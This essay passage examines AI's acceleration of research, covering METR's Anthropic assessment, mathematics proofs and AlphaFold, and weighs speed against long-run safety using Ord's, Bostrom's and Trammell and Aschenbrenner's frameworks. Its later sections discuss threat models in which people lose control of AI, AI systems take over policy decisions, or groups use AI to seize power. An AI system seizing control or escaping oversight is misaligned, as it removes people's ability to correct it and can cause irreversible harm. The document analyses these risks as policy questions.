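The most direct attempt to answer this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had probably been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

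Put beside Anthropic's own figures, the estimate suggests how much of a gain can disappear between the task and the field.

| What the figure measures | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Second quarter of 2026 with 2024 | 8 times |
| Researchers' output, by their own estimate | March 2026, with AI and without | 4 times |
| The company's overall AI progress, by METR's estimate | The year to October 2026 with the 19 months before | About 2 times |

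The dates and methods differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction and asks how much faster researchers must be for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3 times.
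2. Researchers need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a growing amount of help just to keep up the new pace. This brings her estimate to about 10 times.

She notes that Anthropic staff informally estimate that the company's internal models speed them up about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but people have badly misjudged their own speed before, and each of her steps rests on a rough assumption.

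The second step assumes that computing for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing, because otherwise their ideas would wait in a queue. In the model he uses, progress in software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

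Tripling the pace of software progress through labour alone would require more than seven times as much labour. If computing grows in step with labour, both need only triple, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain the speed-up. That does not address Tadepalli's point, which is about computing for experiments. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more computing because AI had made its researchers faster, AI also caused the part of the speed-up that came from the extra computing, though only because the company had the money for the chips.

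The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024. The 2024 speed-up was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also became about twice as fast. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar amount. Perhaps Anthropic was later to train reasoning models on a large scale. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI now accounts for most of the faster pace.

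METR's reasons for that judgement are not public. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published evidence is weaker. METR's estimates of the speed-up from test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and the estimate was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of public models alone would fit a single jump at the release of Mythos, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

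Future data could help distinguish between the explanations. A new training method that arrived late would speed up progress once, and the pace would then stay at the new rate. If AI is responsible, the pace should keep rising as AI takes over more of the research, perhaps to three or four times the old rate by late 2027. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

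The gradualist forecast that AI will not double the overall pace of AI research while people still do an essential part of it has therefore held only narrowly. If progress at Anthropic has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. Tadepalli's figures imply less than 1.5 times. In August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By November, the company was telling investors that it might "imminently" reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires a doubling. Even a gain of 1.5 times would support premise 3 of the argument for early acceleration within AI research, though it would not yet show that the gain will last.

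### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematicians need no factories, patients or permits, and computers can check proofs, so weak links should hold AI back less in mathematics than in almost any other field.

The results of 2026 fit that expectation. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Over the next 25 years, people solved only one of them.

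AI has also sped up the checking of older proofs. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a project with the same goal in 2024, with five years of funding. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the company Axiom Math, reports that its staff and dozens of agents took 24 days to check the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the agents found mostly minor errors in it.

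Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of what quantum computers can do faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day and improved the result twice after its operators moved it on to related problems.

At least as measured by famous open problems, these gains extend beyond single tasks to the whole field. No plausible estimate of the old trend would have put the Riemann hypothesis and a checked classification of finite simple groups within two months of each other. The systems responsible are still below human level, so mathematics is the best evidence so far that partial machine intelligence can speed up a whole field.

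A defender of the threshold view can reasonably answer that machines may already match the best people at proving theorems, so the great speed-up came when they reached human level in that one skill. If every field has its own threshold, the view is still tenable, but it no longer implies that civilisation will speed up only once machines can do everything.

The speed-up could also be temporary. Mathematicians have accumulated famous problems over centuries, and machines may be working through the ones they are suited to solve. Once those are solved, progress would depend on finding new questions worth asking. If progress then returned to its old pace, the burst of solutions would have raised the level of mathematical knowledge but not its long-run growth rate.

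In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

If the medallists are right about the goal, people are a weak link again, because they have to read a proof and absorb its ideas before it counts as progress. Machines might shorten this step by explaining proofs better, but not much by producing them faster. Clark defines the singularity as a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. On the medallists' view, much of the mathematics produced in such a period would not yet be progress.

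Both measures matter for the pace of civilisation. Engineers can use a new algorithm without understanding why it works, and a machine can build on a theorem that no person has read. But many earlier discoveries came from people who understood an old proof well enough to see where else its ideas applied. If nobody develops that understanding, machines will have to find those uses as well.

The spread of AI among mathematicians is weaker evidence about the speed of research. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The contribution might be a central idea or an edited paragraph, and mathematicians who disclose it may not have worked any faster.

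### Proteins and the wait for experiments

AI has also had a major success in biology, with very different consequences. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system could predict many shapes about as accurately as experiments measure them. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, whereas laboratories had worked out the shapes of roughly 200,000 in half a century.

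The speed-up for this one task was enormous. It also helped biologists, who can look up a predicted shape in seconds and plan better experiments. But a predicted shape is only the first step towards a new medicine. Chemists still have to find a molecule that acts on the protein, check whether it is poisonous, and test it in patients for years. Most candidates fail in those trials, often because the protein matters less to the disease than researchers had hoped.

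US regulators approved about 50 new drugs a year shortly before AlphaFold, and about 50 in 2024. This is weak evidence against a later effect, because a drug that began with an AlphaFold prediction in 2021 could easily still be in trials. But it does show that a field can go for years without visibly speeding up after machines have nearly solved one of its hardest problems.

AI could shorten the wait by choosing better drug candidates, so that fewer trials fail, or by designing trials that need fewer patients, but it cannot remove the wait altogether. Anthropic, which expects AI to transform medicine, concedes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

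## Which kinds of usefulness change the long-run future

Speeding up progress is different from improving the long-run future. If AI finds a cure in 2035 that doctors would otherwise have found in 2045, patients in that decade gain a great deal, but people born in 2100 have the cure either way. If AI helps to prevent a nuclear war, the benefit may never appear in national output, yet everyone born afterwards may owe their life to it. Growth figures are therefore a poor guide to which uses of AI matter most over centuries.

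### The future as an area under a curve

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, uses a graph to compare such effects. The height of the curve shows how good things are for humanity at each moment, in value per year. The area under it is the total value of the future, which equals the average height multiplied by the number of years. "Value" can mean happiness minus suffering, or include knowledge, art and the natural world, as long as it makes sense to add up the value of different years. A year in the distant future counts as much as an equally good year now.

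Ord describes four simple ways to change the curve. An advancement moves all of it earlier, so that every stage arrives, say, a year sooner. A speed-up compresses it, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A gain adds the same amount of value to every future year, and an enhancement raises the value of every future year by the same percentage.

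These terms don't match the economic ones. A level gain in income is usually an advancement, like the 10% rise in the first section that put people permanently about five years ahead. Faster growth is a speed-up in this sense only if it lasts as long as civilisation does.

### Bringing all progress forward by a year

Suppose life today is worth 1 unit of value a year, and will be worth 10 units a year by the end of civilisation. Now suppose a burst of faster progress puts everything a year ahead, including science, wealth, institutions and moral attitudes. People then skip one year at today's level and lose 1 unit of value.

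The gain depends on how civilisation ends. If it ends on a fixed date, perhaps because the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, people get an extra year at the final level. That year is worth 10 units, so the net benefit is 9. The benefit is the same whether the end is a thousand years away or a billion.

But faster progress might also bring extinction a year closer, if some future invention always leads to extinction soon after people discover it. Nothing then replaces the skipped year, so the net result is a loss of 1 unit. For most of history, people would be better off on any given date than they would have been without the burst, but they would live through the same stages as before, minus one year.

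If a year is worth *v*₀ now and *v*τ at the end, the benefit of gaining *δt* years is roughly (*v*τ − *v*₀) × *δt* when the end date is fixed. If the end also comes *δt* years earlier, the benefit is roughly −*v*₀ × *δt*.

Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) counts asteroids and the death of the sun among the endings with a fixed date. It counts nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence among those that progress can bring forward. Ord doesn't say which kind is more likely. He argues that even if historians prove that progress has improved people's lives, they won't have shown that more of it is good, because their evidence doesn't address whether progress also shortens the future.

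The other changes can be much larger. The table assumes that civilisation lasts another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, and that an average year is worth 8 units.

| Change | Net value if the end has a fixed date | Net value if faster progress brings the end forward |
|---|---|---|
| All progress arrives one year earlier | +9 | −1 |
| All progress is 1% faster forever | +19,800 | −79,200 |
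| Every future year is better by 0.01 units | +10,000 | +10,000 |
| Every future year is 1% better | +80,000 | +80,000 |
| The chance of surviving this century rises by one percentage point | +80,000 | +80,000 |

These gaps are so large because we assumed a future of a million years. If civilisation had only 200 years left in any case, a percentage point of survival would be worth 16 units, not much more than the 9 from a year's progress, so anyone who expects a short future has good reason to care about speed.

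Few changes belong in the larger rows, because a change qualifies only if it would never have happened otherwise. Ord notes that farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably made it start earlier rather than making it possible. Most discoveries are like this, because somebody else would usually have made them later.

Even a large acceleration may be only an advancement, which makes the same future arrive sooner. Suppose output can grow 1,000-fold before it reaches a physical limit. This takes about 350 years at 2% annual growth and about 235 years at 3%. The faster growth reaches the limit about 115 years sooner, but the two futures are alike once both have reached it. In a future of a million years, that gain is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by a hundredth of a percentage point.

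### Why safety seems to matter more than speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the opposite idea, that delay causes an enormous loss. The group of galaxies around the Milky Way contains roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling these stars would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. This seems to support developing technology as fast as possible.

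Bostrom argues that the value of settling the stars is a reason to put safety before speed, because whether people ever settle them matters far more than when. People today might change the date of settlement by years or decades, but galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years. He therefore concludes that cutting the risk of extinction, or of some equally permanent failure, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

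This conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. Some philosophers think we have duties only to people who are alive now or who will come to exist anyway. On that view, Bostrom says, extinction would be bad mainly because each living person would lose an average of about 40 years of life. That would be a terrible disaster, but on a similar scale to poverty and disease. Speed would also matter more. If advanced medicine could keep some of today's people alive for centuries, a delay of 50 years would deprive most of them of that chance. Someone with this view has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the near-certainty of dying of old age.

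Civilisation can also change permanently without going extinct. In his 2013 thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead called lasting changes to civilisation's path "trajectory changes". Ord credits Beckstead and Bostrom with the idea of history as a path through many dimensions, such as technology, cooperation and wisdom. Civilisation can move faster or slower along the same path, or it can take a different one. A world that spent a million years under a cruel dictatorship would have taken a different path from a free one, even if both grew equally rich.

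Christiano applies similar reasoning to progress in general. He accepts that economic and technological progress has been very good for people and will probably be good for the next few generations. But he argues that it can't continue forever, so people in the distant future will live after it has ended, however fast it is today. If someone had replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the following century would have been much more pleasant, but after that the same things would have happened 100 years earlier.

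He also argues that humans create nearly all the problems that could permanently harm civilisation. Faster progress therefore brings the problems forward almost as quickly as the solutions. He thinks it matters more which arrives first.

Natural disasters are an exception, because they can happen at any level of technology. If progress helps people survive an asteroid or a supervolcano, it is better to have it sooner. But the risk is small. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of a natural disaster wiping out humanity in any year is less than one in 870,000. Avoiding a whole year of that risk would be worth at most about 9 units on the table's scale. That would be enough to turn the loss of 1 unit into a benefit, but it is tiny compared with the value of raising the chance of survival by one percentage point.

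One could also avoid Christiano's conclusion by denying that progress reaches a limit. If life kept improving by a fixed percentage every year until the end, an advancement would act like an enhancement, because each future year would be better by that percentage. Ord doubts that value can grow like this for very long. Even if people spread through space at the speed of light, the resources they could reach would grow only with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth.

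If the order of inventions matters more than their speed, people should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, a policy usually called differential technological development. For example, a government might pay for faster vaccine production while restricting research that makes viruses more contagious. Ord points out that if advancing all progress together is bad, but advancing some parts is good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything.

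### The case for hurrying through a dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the best argument on the other side. They agree that survival matters enormously, but argue that faster progress often makes it more likely.

In their simplest model, the danger in any year depends only on the level of technology. A world in which many people can engineer a virus, but nobody can produce a vaccine within weeks, is dangerous for as long as it stays that way. The total danger is the danger per year at each level of technology, multiplied by the time civilisation spends there:

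total danger = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) is the danger per year at that level, and *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances. The chance of survival is *e* to the power of minus the total danger. Since speed is in the denominator, going faster reduces the danger accumulated at every level.

Suppose civilisation has to pass through 50 dangerous years, each with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, before it becomes safe. Its chance of survival is 78%. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 88%. If progress stops partway through, the 0.5% annual risk never ends, and the chance of surviving the next 139 years is 50%.

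This changes the one-year example, because skipping a year of that period would raise the chance of survival by about 0.4 percentage points, worth roughly 31,000 units on the table's scale. Ord accepts in principle that an advancement could be good even with a moving end if it skipped the risk in the period it jumped over.

Faster growth may also help by making people richer. As incomes rise, an extra dollar of spending matters less to people and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more income for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that danger can then rise and later fall as an economy grows, much as air pollution has done in many rich countries. In their model, growth improves safety largely because a richer society regulates dangerous technology more strictly.

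The argument is weaker when the danger comes from taking each new step. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls this "step hazard", as opposed to the "state hazard" of living with technology that already exists. If ten future inventions each carry a 2% risk of catastrophe when first tried, the chance of surviving all ten is 82%, however quickly they arrive. If haste makes people careless and raises each risk to 3%, the chance falls to 74%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on this kind of danger.

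They also show what can happen when only some kinds of progress speed up. In one example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology makes the world more dangerous. If that technology advances slowly enough, the yearly danger shrinks fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting indefinitely. If it advances somewhat faster, the total danger over time grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain. AI could easily speed up progress unevenly, since it can write software much faster than a parliament can pass a law.

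A third weakness is that the benefits of wealth depend on sensible policy. Carl Shulman, quoted in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that an early draft treated safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. A country that slows down for safety bears the cost itself, while the rest of the world shares the benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that AI systems might take control of such decisions before people realise that growth is increasing the risk. If those systems' values can no longer change, extra wealth may never lead to extra caution.

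Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a more moderate claim in the latest version of their paper. They find that if some risky technology already exists, the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a strong argument against stopping all technological progress, but a weaker one for building more capable AI quickly, because much of the danger may come from the new systems themselves.

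Gan's model of an AI company shows how much can depend on what people do with extra time. It starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that if the company develops AI at full speed for 18 months, there is a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. Slowing down alone does not help, because each step is still as dangerous and people live with each risky system for longer. But the company can use the delay for safety research. In one plan, it first devotes all its computing to safety. Because its computing supply doubles every six months, it can later follow the original development path with a smaller share of its computing and continue the safety work at the same time.

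This plan delays development by no more than a year and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The 75% figure is a guess. The plan also works only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Even so, in the model the same delay can be harmful or very valuable, depending on which research continues during it.

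### Sorting the uses of partial machine intelligence

The uses of today's AI differ greatly in their effects on growth and on the long-run future.

| Use | Likely effect on the pace of progress | When it would change the long-run future |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience and income | Level gain | If richer people buy much more safety before the most dangerous technologies arrive |
| General research | Acceleration, if AI keeps taking over tasks faster than problems get harder | If it shortens a dangerous period or brings protective inventions first |
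| AI research that feeds on itself | Acceleration, at first mainly within AI | If it leaves people too little time to make good decisions, or speeds up safety work more than other work |
| Defence against catastrophe | Little or none | If it arrives in time to stop a disaster from which people could not recover |
| Better collective judgement | Probably a level gain | If people in power use it before they make decisions that are hard to reverse |
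| New means of destruction or control | None needed | If the damage or the new regime is permanent |

Faster economic growth is the use most people notice, but it probably matters least in the long run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites evidence that richer societies invest more in safety and are less likely to go to war. But an extra percentage point of annual growth for five years makes people only about 5% richer, which is unlikely to change their attitude to risk much.

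General research is more likely to change the long-run future, although much depends on the subject. Developing cheap clean energy sooner could help a civilisation get through a period of dangerous climate change. Proving a new theorem sooner probably would not change the distant future, unless someone used the theorem to do something irreversible.

AI research may have the largest effect because it influences when human-level machines arrive and how well people have prepared for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the number of AI researchers a company could run was growing about 25-fold a year, which they calculated by multiplying 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing by a tenfold improvement in efficiency. Human research effort was growing by less than 5% a year. Once the AI effort rivals the human one, they expect a century of technological progress within a decade.

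One argument is that acceleration itself can change civilisation's trajectory, because events would speed up more than people's ability to think and negotiate, leaving less time to correct mistakes. If every process in society sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the US government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a much riskier course.

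Whether anything permanent happens depends on which mistakes people make. They regularly make bad decisions about taxes or roads and repair them later, but a bad decision about who controls an army of robots could be impossible to reverse.

Defensive uses may not show up in growth figures, because an economy that avoids a pandemic carries on as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest installing ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to detect new diseases. AI could help design or run all of these. But most epidemics kill many people without ending civilisation, so better vaccines usually bring a level gain. They change the trajectory only if they prevent a permanent disaster, so they must be ready before someone releases the worst pathogen.

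AI could also help people make better decisions together. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. They also suggest that rival governments could let AI negotiators exchange secrets and agree on a deal, then erase everything except the result from the negotiators' memory. This might allow treaties that neither side could safely discuss today.

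The experiment is encouraging, but a machine that can argue people out of a false belief can probably also argue them into one. Good advice also has to reach those with power, and politicians often choose advisers for loyalty. Better judgement is therefore likely to matter most if officials learn to use and test such tools before a crisis.

### Harm can arrive before the benefits

The last use in the table does not depend on acceleration. If weak links delay the benefits of AI but not its dangers, as Jones argues, dangerous uses will arrive before much of the wealth that might have persuaded people to pay for safety, which weakens the case for hurrying.

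His point doesn't apply to every kind of harm. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to obtain materials, grow the pathogen and release it, and failure at any step can stop the attack. These weak links protect people against some attackers, but the protection fades as AI gets better at the steps that have been hardest for amateurs. Defence has weak links too, since a vaccine design is of little use until someone has tested, manufactured and distributed the vaccine.

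Control over people may require even fewer advances. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that automated armies and bureaucracies could remove this limit on a ruler's power. The machines would only have to be good at fighting, watching people and running offices, not better than everyone at everything. A regime could also copy the values of its AI systems exactly from one generation of machines to the next, so it might last far longer than any human government.

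MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions come too early to leave to superintelligence. They are replying to people who expect superintelligence and think such problems can wait, because nothing else will matter if it is unsafe, and it will solve the remaining problems if it is safe. But before it arrives, a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. The group would then control superintelligence when it came, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have some power.

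Other opportunities disappear once people know who has won the race to superintelligence. Suppose two countries each think they have a 20% chance of winning and controlling everything. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% share, so they could agree now to divide the benefits. Once one has won, it has no reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and that the last major agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.

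On this argument, the long-run question is separate from the economic one. Even if the threshold view is right that growth will stay near its old trend until machines reach human level, people might make the most important decisions of the century before then, with or against the advice of partial machine intelligence. They may also make no irreversible decisions in that period. The case for preparing is still strong, because preparation usually takes little effort compared with the harm of a permanent mistake.

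### Stopping at narrow tools

If partial systems can supply most of the benefits, perhaps nobody needs to build human-level machines. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes this case in a 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes mainly from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. Developers could still build systems with one or two of these properties, such as a brilliant program that only predicts protein shapes. He would prevent the full combination through limits on computing and strict legal liability.

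AlphaFold shows that a narrow tool can solve an important scientific problem without being able to plan or act in the world. Narrow systems also seem capable of several tasks that could improve the long-run future, including detecting diseases, checking software for weaknesses and forecasting. On a total view of the kind Bostrom considers, a noticeable reduction in the risk of extinction would far outweigh even a delay of several decades.

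The lost benefits could still be very large for people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, and some of them might have lived if human-level machines had sped up medicine. Narrow tools would also leave many tasks to people, and those tasks would hold back growth. Someone who gives little weight to future generations, or who thinks the danger is slight, could reasonably consider these losses too great to accept.

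Competition makes restraint harder. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that if the leading country stopped improving its best systems, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. A country that stopped at narrow tools would therefore gain little time unless its rivals stopped too. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such races reward whoever takes the most risks and push more careful competitors to lower their standards. An agreement to stop would have to let each side check what the other was doing. Computing power is a natural thing to limit and check because large data centres are hard to hide, but the limits would have to get stricter as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

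Tools are also difficult to keep narrow. Drexler's comprehensive AI services are each limited to one kind of task, yet together they can do everything. If a developer connected a planning tool, a programming tool and a research tool, the combined system might have the generality and autonomy that the law was meant to prevent. The most useful systems are already broad. GPT-6 Astra can write programs, prove theorems and work independently for hours, so a strict version of the proposal would require companies to withdraw products that people rely on.

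A narrow tool can still be dangerous, as a program that could only design viruses or only identify a government's critics would be. Limits on generality and autonomy protect better against machines escaping human control than against people misusing them.

Some proposals therefore restrict what companies do with AI without limiting how general it can be. The AI Futures Project's options, as Gan describes them, include a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for their own AI research. Another would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing for customers and 25% for published safety research. Either rule would slow the loop in which AI improves AI while letting customers keep using powerful general systems. The first would be hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to know which model each researcher was using, and the same model can answer customers'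 questions and write the code for its successor.
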